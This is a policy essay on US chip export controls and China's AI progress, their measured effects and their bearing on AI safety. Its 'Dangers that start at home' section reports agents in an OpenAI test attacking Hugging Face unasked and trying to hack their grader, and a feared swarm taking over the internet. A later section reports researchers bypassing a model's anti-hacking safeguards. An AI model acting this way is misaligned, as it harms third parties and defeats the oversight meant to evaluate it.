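Huawei at first relied on foreign-made dies for its Ascend chips. According to The Decoder, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei got around the controls to stockpile more than 2.9 million Ascend dies made by TSMC. SMIC, China's leading foundry, can now replace them. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027. A wafer is a silicon disc that a foundry cuts into many dies, and Huawei would need at most 20,000 wafers a month to make millions of dies.

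SMIC's dies are worse, however, in large part because of the equipment controls. Without the most advanced lithography machines, SMIC fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC fits 224 million with the process for Nvidia's Rubin chips, according to Epoch AI. A larger share of SMIC's dies are also faulty. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to get from starting a wafer to a finished Ascend, while similar work at TSMC takes about three months, according to Tom's Hardware.

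Memory is an even tighter limit. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips it estimates for that year, about 510,000 depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and only about 240,000 contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

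The remaining 750,000 use slower, more plentiful memory. Huawei designed this version mainly for reading a user's prompt, which needs less memory bandwidth than writing the answer, and saved the scarce memory for another version. Epoch AI interprets the split as a response to the shortage. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

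### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It measures China's lag on each day since 2023 by finding when the best American model last scored no higher than the best Chinese model did that day, counting scores within a point of each other as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest early on, because no Chinese model passed OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, until May 2024. By December 2025, when the data end, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

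The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own published results suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI estimated each model's ability together with the difficulty of each question, which let it put results from many tests on one scale.

CAISI's figure is better than DeepSeek's, even though CAISI, like BIS, belongs to the Commerce Department and so might want to find a large gap. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and two of them were not public, so developers could not have trained on them. DeepSeek, by contrast, chose which results to publish.

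The lag also depends heavily on the subject. On one mathematics competition, V4 Pro scored 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent. On CAISI's hard cybersecurity problems, the scores were about 32 and 71 percent. A lag measured on cybersecurity alone would be a poor guide to the overall gap between the two countries.

Epoch AI also measures the gap between open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed ones, which people often confuse with the gap between China and the United States. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The two comparisons usually give similar results because most leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed. But Alibaba, a Chinese company, keeps some of its Qwen models closed, and OpenAI and Google have released open ones. If an American company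 published the weights of its best model, the open-weight lag would disappear, but China would move closer to the frontier only to the extent that its developers learned from the weights.

| Comparison | Lag | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese and best American models (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average | 2023 to December 2025 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier (CAISI) | About 8 months | April 2026 |
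| The same, on DeepSeek's own results (CAISI) | About 2 months | April 2026 |
| Best open-weight and best closed models from any country (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average | January to May 2026 |

None of these numbers is exact to the month. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that companies release models at intervals, so a trailing model rarely has exactly the score of an earlier leader. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026. That falls between GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored about 153.5 in November. Kimi was eight months behind GPT-5 and five months behind Gemini 3 Pro.

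Similarly, the four-month open-weight lag corresponds to 8 points on the index. At the frontier's average pace of 14 points a year, which Epoch AI measured separately, gaining 8 points would take about seven months.

### The missing comparison

Researchers can't measure the controls' effect directly because they can't observe how AI in China would have developed without them. The next best comparison would be a trend from before October 2022, but Epoch AI's index begins in January 2023. Chinese developers were already well behind by then, and Nvidia was still legally selling them the A800 and H800, so the controls can hardly explain much of that early gap. Whatever caused that gap may also explain some of today's.

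The controls may also prove stronger than they look now. A company that stocked up before a rule took effect can train on those chips for years. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's compute, with a very wide margin of error. Huawei's output in 2025 depended on foreign dies and memory that it could not easily replace. A control may therefore not have its full effect until stocks run out, long after it was issued.

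Comparing national shares can also overstate the effect of the controls. American cloud companies have spent enormous sums on chips, which lowers China's share whether or not the controls work. Chinese companies might not have spent as much even if they had been free to buy any chip.

One can still roughly estimate part of the loss. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to 224,000 H100s. The same number of H100s would have given the buyers about 1.3 million more H100-equivalents, nearly half of ChinaTalk's total for the whole country. The true loss was smaller, because the buyers probably could not have afforded as many H100s. But even a quarter of the 1.3 million would be a substantial amount of compute for China.

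### Training one model and serving many users

A shortage of chips affects these two jobs very differently. Training a model is a single large task that ends. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's V3, the model on which it built R1, took about 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. Ten thousand of them could train V3 in ten days, and 10,000 chips is less than half a percent of ChinaTalk's estimate for China. This calculation leaves out experiments and failed attempts, which can take more compute than the final run, but China would have enough chips even if the total were several times as large.

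A national shortage therefore need not prevent one company from building one good model, and several companies have built one. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, it noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models at China's own frontier.

If ever larger training runs keep producing better models, the controls should slow China most in the largest runs. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from the American company xAI, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, almost 150 times as many as V3. At the same efficiency, 100,000 H100s would need nearly five months. China has that many chips, but they are scattered across many owners and several countries, and whoever gathered them would have to take them from other work.

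AI companies need chips continuously to serve users, and they need more as more people use their models and ask for longer tasks. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and used about half of them to serve around a billion people. That half is about 30 percent of ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China. A Chinese company that wanted to match OpenAI's service would have to take a large share of the country's chips from its competitors.

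Counting chips in H100-equivalents exaggerates the shortage somewhat, because serving models depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. ChinaTalk calls the H20 arguably better than an H100 for this work. But Epoch AI's comparison by memory bandwidth still puts Huawei's output of chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory at only 1.4 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2028.

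The chip shortage has not yet made Chinese AI expensive to use. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests. This is somewhat surprising, because a company short of chips might be expected to charge a lot for using its models. V4 Pro may need less computing for each answer, or DeepSeek may be accepting low profits to win customers.

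### What DeepSeek's success proves

Many people concluded from DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 that the controls had failed. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes a similar argument. It accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources, but says that developers adapt by using memory more efficiently and training on data that other models generate. It argues that AI no longer advances by raw computing power alone, so a policy aimed at hardware is based on a misunderstanding of the technology.

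*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) points out that DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s. These were nearly full-strength versions of the H100 that the 2022 rule still allowed. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s before BIS closed the gap in October 2023. DeepSeek's success therefore mainly shows that the first rule set its limit in the wrong place. It is poor evidence about how well a control that kept those chips out would have worked.

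DeepSeek had more trouble with its next model, R2. According to Epoch AI, it tried to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. This is one of the few cases where a shortage of foreign chips visibly delayed a particular Chinese model, and the immediate problem was Huawei's software.

Efficient training is a weaker objection to the controls than it seems, because a better training method also helps a company with ten times as many chips. DeepSeek publishes its models, so American developers can study them too. The objection would be stronger if extra compute stopped being useful beyond some point, but the pace at which American companies are buying compute gives little sign of that.

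Still, the controls have not kept Chinese developers well away from the frontier. China's share of the world's compute has fallen, but its models were about as far behind in April 2026, on CAISI's measure, as they had been on average since 2023, on Epoch AI's. Supporters who cite the scarcity of chips as proof of success claim too much, because the purpose of the controls was to slow what China could do with AI. The shortage may take longer to show up in models. A follower may also need much less compute than a leader, since it knows which ideas worked.

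### Did the controls change what Chinese developers do?

Jin and colleagues looked for adaptation in developers' behavior on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, around four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They compared how often developers in China and the United States copied code repositories related to large language models in the weeks around each event. They made the same comparison for other code to remove changes that affected all programming.

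Copying rose by 0.143 copies per repository per week in China and by 0.012 in the United States. The difference is about one extra copy a week for every eight repositories. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that Chinese developers turn to open AI software, which nobody can take away from them, when access to American technology becomes uncertain.

The evidence is weaker than the study's design suggests. GitHub's records did not show each developer's location, so the study assigned any copy made before 6 p.m. by the recorded time to China and the rest to the United States. The 18 hours assigned to China must include copies made by many developers in Europe and India. DeepSeek also released V3 about three weeks after the December 2024 rule, and an impressive free model could by itself have led developers to copy AI code.

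Jin and colleagues also found that, relative to American researchers, Chinese researchers wrote more papers after 2022 than before on making AI run with less computing power. But the measure subtracts one country's paper count from the other's without adjusting for how much AI research each produces, and China's AI research was growing quickly overall. Jin and colleagues describe these patterns as associations and do not claim that the controls caused them.

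### Have the controls helped Huawei?

One of the oldest objections to export controls is that they push the target country to become self-sufficient. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which then has more money for research and more customers to report faults. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's software is good partly because leading AI companies push it to its limits and expose problems, and Chinese developers could do the same for Huawei as the controls move more work onto Huawei's Ascend chips. There are early signs of this shift. By early 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, which Epoch AI attributes to the pause in Nvidia's official exports after the United States tightened controls on its H20 chip.

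Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency anyway. Jin and colleagues note that China's five-year plans of 2016 and 2021 had already made technological self-reliance a national priority, so the goal predates the October 2022 rule.

But a plan does not guarantee that companies will buy Chinese chips. Chinese AI companies still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them, and far fewer would have put up with Huawei's software without the controls. The chip controls therefore probably sped up buyers' switch to Chinese chips. But the controls on chipmaking equipment and memory have limited how many Chinese chips are available and how good they can be, so it makes little sense to judge the chip controls apart from the equipment controls.

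So far the limits on supply have mattered more. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 even if China expanded its memory production about eighteenfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. That is at most 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Huawei is working on a way to stack layers of circuits, which would partly make up for the lithography machines it cannot buy, but it does not plan to use the method in an Ascend chip before 2030.

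## Do the controls make AI safer?

Nobody has measured how the controls affect AI safety. Each argument about their effect assumes that a control changes who has chips, that this changes how developers or governments behave, and that their behaviour makes a disaster more or less likely. Some of these steps have evidence behind them, while others hold only in a mathematical model. On the evidence so far, the controls could make AI safer, but mainly if the country imposing them also makes its own developers careful, which an export control does not do.

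### A lead as a budget for caution

Export controls could make AI safer by giving the leading developer enough time to take safety measures without losing its lead. A long round of testing, or rebuilding a training method that went wrong, might delay a developer by six months. A developer four months ahead of its closest rival would end up two months behind, so it has a strong reason to skip the measure. If export controls extended its lead to twelve months, it could take the measure and still be six months ahead.

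Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe. He said the country could stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back, but that speeding up would use the time needed for caution. He admitted that the plan "may be futile".

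The two-year lead in his example is much longer than any researchers have measured. If the lead were seven or eight months, a measure that took six months would leave a month or two, and nobody knows how much of the lead comes from the controls.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this idea mathematically as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

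Now suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the best team leads the next by Δ. If the second team accepts defeat, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), where *s* is the leader's safety level. To win instead, it must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is also about what winning would then be worth to it. Cutting pays only if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of

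*s* = Δ/*e* (or 1, if Δ is larger than *e*)

and no more. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader's safety level is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Doubling the lead doubles the safety level, and so does halving the enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues also give a formula for the average risk when capabilities are random. If capability and corner-cutting matter about equally (capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1), it produces these figures:

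| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 67% |

Nobody knows the true value of any input, so these aren't forecasts. The formula is useful because it shows where people disagree about export controls. Supporters think the controls increase Δ, while many critics think they increase *e*. If a control doubled both, the leader would be just as careless as before.

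### Do leaders spend the lead?

In the model, the leader always uses a longer lead to improve safety. This follows from the assumption that the leader wants to avoid disaster and knows how to. Real developers might use the extra time to get further ahead instead.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a racing game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. After five rounds, each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

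The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful under a 90 percent ceiling than a 60 percent one, and that a player's general willingness to take risks would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, while players who were ahead chose it less often.

This is weak support for the idea that being ahead leads to more caution. The effect of position was barely statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). That effect is also for cases where both players had just chosen Safe. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, there was no sign that being ahead made them more careful. The opponent's last move predicted a player's choice better than position did, since players tended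 to answer Unsafe with Unsafe. The game is also very different from AI development, because a setback in the game hurts only the player who took the risk, while a company's mistake could hurt everyone.

The result is also a problem for supporters of export controls. If falling behind makes people reckless, controls that put Chinese developers behind may make them reckless. In the 2013 model this would not matter, because only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) uses a newer model in which research creates a danger that all the competitors share. That seems more realistic, because a laboratory in second place can still release a model that helps someone build a weapon.

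Evidence from the companies is mixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a good part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Neither account settles the matter, because Amodei has an interest in defending his company and Coxon has an interest in justifying his resignation.

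The US government has shown little wish to use its lead over China as a chance to slow AI development. In September 2026, nearly four years after the chip controls began, President Trump opposed calls for a slowdown and treated the lead as a reason to keep going. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he said that the United States was ahead of China, stressed the importance of staying there, and added that "whoever wins AI wins".

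### When the closest rival is across town

The Δ in the formula is the distance to the second-best team, whatever its country. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto judges that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier. If he is right, a control on China doesn't change the gap between them, which is the lead that matters most to either company.

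Suppose the leading AI company is two months ahead of an American rival and eight months ahead of the best Chinese company, and tighter export controls extend only the lead over the Chinese company, to fourteen months. A safety measure that delayed the leader by six months would still put it four months behind its American rival. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that the harmful race is this domestic one, among a few lightly regulated companies competing for market share and investors' money, and that Anthropic is currently winning it.

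Amodei's answer, which he gave to ChinaTalk, is that American companies "can all be brought under the same law". If that law made them all spend the six months, none would lose its place to another. No authority can impose such a law on both the United States and China, so he would use export controls against China and legislation for American companies.

This is the most convincing version of the argument that a lead makes AI safer, but it requires both the export controls and the law. Without the law, the controls give the leading companies extra time that competition will push them to use to develop AI faster. In November 2026 Amodei was still outlining what the law might contain, including audits, outside evaluators inside the companies and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

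### Do the controls make the race worse?

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that American policymakers have come to believe that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across the board) will gain a decisive advantage over all others. In its account, chip controls follow from that belief and also reveal it to Beijing. Each side then has a reason to attack the other's data centres before the other reaches AGI.

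The author worries most about Taiwan. If Chinese leaders thought American companies were about to succeed with chips TSMC makes there, they might act against the island when they otherwise would not. This is possible, but the essay offers no evidence that Chinese leaders think this way, and a war over Taiwan would have many other causes.

The same essay argues that the controls have blocked an international safety regime, since no rules can work worldwide without China's government and companies. Several leading Chinese AI organisations are on American blacklists, which makes it harder for them even to attend conferences. But "blocked" overstates the effect, because the two countries have kept some contact on AI safety under the controls. The author was at a meeting in Paris in February 2025 where China presented its own AI safety institute, and notes that Chinese researchers joined staff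 from Anthropic and OpenAI at a safety meeting in Singapore later that year. In September 2026, the United States took steps towards an incident hotline with China. No leading Chinese AI company attended the Singapore meeting, but nobody has shown that the controls were the reason.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would also leave less time for alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), hinder cooperation between the United States and China on safety research, and encourage secrecy. In the 2013 model, however, the risk is lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, because a leader who can see a rival close behind takes more risks. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust one another enough to reach an agreement.

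There is better evidence that talk of a race weakens domestic safety rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for governments dropping safeguards because they think safeguards will make them lose the race. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, though it never became law. Supporters of the ban warned that America would otherwise lose to China.

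Abiri argues that the sacrifice is pointless because leads disappear quickly. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. That figure probably overstates the change, since test scores bunch together as models approach the maximum, and the gap measured in months has narrowed far less. But if he is right that leads are short, that also weakens the case for using a lead to improve safety.

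He argues against deregulation, not chip controls, and a government could choose one without the other. A government that can hold a rival back with export controls has less excuse for scrapping its own safety rules. In practice, the same fear of China helps win support for both policies. Nobody has separated the controls' effect on this rivalry from the effects of the two countries' other disputes, so the claim that the controls increase hostility is plausible but unmeasured.

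### Keeping the ability to stop

A government might want export controls even if it has no plan to slow AI down today. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines what could leave governments unable to restrain AI later if they decide it is too dangerous. The restraint he has in mind is a ban on training runs above a certain size, which governments could enforce only if they knew where the chips were.

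Governments could currently find most AI chips, because chipmaking is concentrated and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. Barnett expects that tracking new chips from the factory would be much easier than finding chips that companies have already sold. If chipmaking spread to many more factories, tracking would become harder, and he considers that change difficult to reverse.

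Better algorithms would also weaken a ban based on counting chips. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model needs 100,000 chips today, developers could train its equal in two years with about 11,000 chips at the slow rate, or 28 at the fast rate. The ban might therefore last a decade or fail almost at once, depending on how quickly algorithms improve, which export controls do not affect.

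There is fairly good evidence that controls on chipmaking equipment help keep production concentrated, since Chinese factories still lag badly without foreign machines. The effect of controls on the chips themselves is more doubtful. They push Chinese buyers towards Huawei, and those purchases fund a second supply chain that Washington cannot observe. They also create a reason to smuggle. An open sale of Nvidia chips to a Chinese company would leave at least an invoice, but Barnett notes that smuggled chips may lack the records governments could use to trace them.

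Threatening to withhold chips gives the United States leverage only while China needs them. In 2025, Amodei accepted that China would probably catch up in chipmaking over 10 to 15 years, but he thought this almost irrelevant because he expected the critical period to come by 2030 at the latest. If he is wrong about the date, the United States will have used up its leverage before the critical period.

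Amodei also remarked that a supplier can instantly cut off a customer who rents chips, whereas a customer who owns them can train "model after model". That supports the Silicon Ranch writer's proposal of supervised renting, at least for anyone who wants to be able to impose limits later. Amodei still wanted large-scale renting stopped eventually.

Barnett's plan also requires countries to let foreign inspectors verify their compliance, which export controls can't bring about. He lists refusing inspection among the ways to lose the option of restraint. A policy could keep every advanced factory in friendly countries and still fail if it convinced Beijing never to admit inspectors.

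### Scarcity and open models

A shortage of chips may encourage Chinese developers to build models that border controls can't stop. A company without enough chips to serve millions of users has a reason to publish its model weights, so that customers can run the model on their own hardware, and to make the model efficient enough to run on fewer chips. Barnett estimates that the weights of the top open models take up around a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it.

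Some evidence, mostly from DeepSeek, suggests that chip scarcity makes AI companies more efficient, but the evidence that it makes them more open is weaker. Jin and colleagues could not show that the controls caused the rise in copying of open-source AI code, and companies with plenty of chips publish models too. Amodei told ChinaTalk that companies that start by releasing open weights often stop once they need to make a profit.

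Amodei said in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the cost of reaching a given level of performance had been falling about fourfold a year across the industry, and that companies spend the savings on more powerful models, so chips matter as much as ever. He therefore concluded that DeepSeek's success made the controls more important. His argument is sound on the question of who leads in AI, but a model that doesn't lead can still be dangerous if the wrong people use it.

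People who care about safety disagree about whether open models are dangerous. The Cairo Review essay proposes that the entire industry publish its weights, so that outsiders can see how close anyone is to general intelligence. Barnett thinks the release of a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that the security difference between open and closed models was "overblown" for some purposes, and that the power of the model mattered most. In a July 2026 letter described in *Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026), he wrote that open models from any country pose a potentially greater risk because they are very hard to safeguard or monitor. The two statements are compatible if models became much more capable in between.

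In the same letter, Amodei wrote that distillation lets China build much better models than its chips would normally allow, and so partly get around the chip bans. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, and it takes far less compute than training from scratch.

Nobody knows how these effects add up. With more chips, Chinese companies would train stronger models, and if they kept publishing them, the available open models would be stronger too. The controls might increase the number of open models but make them weaker than they would otherwise be.

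### Dangers that start at home

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, without being asked to. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader" that scored its performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened elsewhere in the industry, including at Anthropic.

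No export control would have prevented this, because the controls don't apply to American companies that buy their chips at home. Nor would they prevent an accident in an American laboratory or stop an American customer from using an American model to do harm. Export controls can reduce these dangers only indirectly, by making a company feel safe enough from foreign rivals to slow down, but OpenAI already had a lead over every Chinese developer.

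The agents in this incident did their damage during an evaluation, which also shows a weakness in some of the theory. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that new capabilities create risk only after a delay, once a company deploys them.

Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. This is a guess, and he himself calls it a worry. But if it is even roughly right, the most urgent danger comes from the laboratories with the most capable models, which are the ones the controls are supposed to keep ahead. Bauschard (2026) presses this point in *The Race to What?*, asking why anyone should assume that the United States will still control its own AI if AI becomes powerful enough to decide everything else.

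### Slowing down while holding back China

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei made that year's most prominent call to slow AI development and also asked for tighter chip controls. His reasons for slowing down were the Hugging Face attack and the fact that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. He was asking companies to take long enough to make their models safe and have outsiders confirm it, not to stop training them.

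His plan has three steps. First, each company gives independent evaluators access like that of its employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* adds that he wanted action against unauthorised distillation, and wanted democracies to have a lead "as large as possible", a phrase Sullivan had used in 2022. In his November sequel, Amodei described the final step as coordinating with China on safety "while also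 holding the line on export controls".

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the plan. China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was seeking technological hegemony. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and models even though he accepts that slowing AI will eventually require China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. That gives the company a commercial motive for supporting restrictions, but it doesn't show that the argument for them is wrong.

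Critics in the West are divided. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but complains that Amodei never says which capabilities the lead should cover, how large it should be or how China would react to it. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi's response to an earlier essay by Amodei, supports the export controls but rejects arguing for them in adversarial terms. That combination is at least possible. In the 2013 model, it would mean trying to increase the capability lead (Δ) without increasing enmity (*e*).

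The larger problem with the plan is that the measured American lead is less than a year. Amodei writes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk. But if American companies slowed by that much and Chinese companies did not, China would take the lead, which Amodei wants to prevent.

In his July letter he argued that China cannot build models more powerful than America's without American chips, because more powerful models take more compute and China can make few chips of its own. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* also credits the export controls with helping to preserve the democracies' lead in compute. But the controls protect the lead only while American models keep getting more powerful. If American companies held their models at a fixed level, Chinese companies would need only enough chips to pass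 that level, and they would get closer to it every year as China made more chips and their algorithms improved.

Ending distillation would help, because a follower that learns from the leader's models slows down when the leader does. Much tighter chip controls would also help if they worked. Neither is certain to gain the United States a full year, and without that year, a long American slowdown depends on China agreeing to slow down too.

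## Can an export control enforce a safety standard?

Amodei's plan depends on a law that would make American companies careful. Without such a law, the US Commerce Department has twice used export controls for a related purpose. In January 2025 its export bureau, BIS, made access to advanced chips depend partly on how well foreign data centres guarded them, but it never enforced the rule. In June 2026 the department required one company to get a licence before giving foreigners access to two AI models, then withdrew the requirement after 18 days. An export control can evidently force a company to accept conditions quickly, but neither measure specified how safe a model has to be.

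### Chips in exchange for security

Under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, advanced chips would have needed a licence for every destination, with terms that varied by country. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*, companies could have sold almost freely to a small group of close allies, and hardly at all to 25 embargoed countries, including China. BIS would have approved exports to all other countries up to a limit.

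Data-centre companies could also apply for a standing authorisation. A "universal" authorisation limited where the company could put its computing power, while a "national" one capped chips for each country. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that BIS attached access and security conditions to both. These conditions were the closest the rule came to a safety standard, because a buyer could improve its position through its own conduct.

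The tiers worked against that idea, because a careful data centre in a middle-tier country faced a cap while a careless one in an allied country generally did not. Security is also only part of safety, since measures that prevent the theft of a dangerous model don't stop its owner from building one.

BIS also put model weights under export control for the first time. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a new control-list entry, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At the efficiency assumed earlier for DeepSeek's V3, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would take about a month to perform that many operations. By Epoch AI's estimates, training xAI's Grok 4 took five times the threshold, and training V3 took about a thirtieth of it.

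The threshold is easy to check, at least for the developer, but it measures training compute rather than danger. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, the slowest rate Barnett cites, then two years after Grok 4 a developer could train an equally capable model with about 5.6 × 10²⁵ operations and export the weights freely.

The rule also exempted open-weight models. Licensing could not have restricted access to them, because anyone can download their weights, but the exemption let a developer avoid the control by publishing its model.

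### A rule that nobody enforced

Several prominent American AI and technology companies complained that the rule would hurt their business without making the country safer, though other AI companies supported it. Allies in the middle tier objected to their ranking. BIS accepted both complaints when it dropped the rule in May 2025. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that the agency's press release cited unnecessary burdens on industry and the relegation of trading partners to "second-tier" status. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" for sharing American AI with trusted countries, according to the Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*.

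After the announcement, the rule was still law, but officials had promised not to enforce it. In February 2026, BIS sent the White House a draft that would have rescinded parts of the rule, then withdrew the draft in March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). BIS formally rescinded the rule that November. Nobody can say whether the security conditions would have worked, because no data centre ever had to meet them.

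### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Participation was voluntary, and Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that the White House had explicitly said it was not making licensing mandatory.

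A week later Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, with strong safeguards, was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners, for use in defending computer systems. The American government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards beforehand. On 10 June, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Amodei called for compulsory testing of such models by a qualified outside body.

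Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign person could access either model. The requirement covered people living in the United States without permanent residence, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

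The concern turned out to be a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, that they had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in hacking. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of how much this mattered. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described the result as a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the bypass had revealed only minor software weaknesses, which other companies' models could also find. Later tests supported Anthropic's account, but Anthropic ran them itself, and the government had published no evidence to compare them with.

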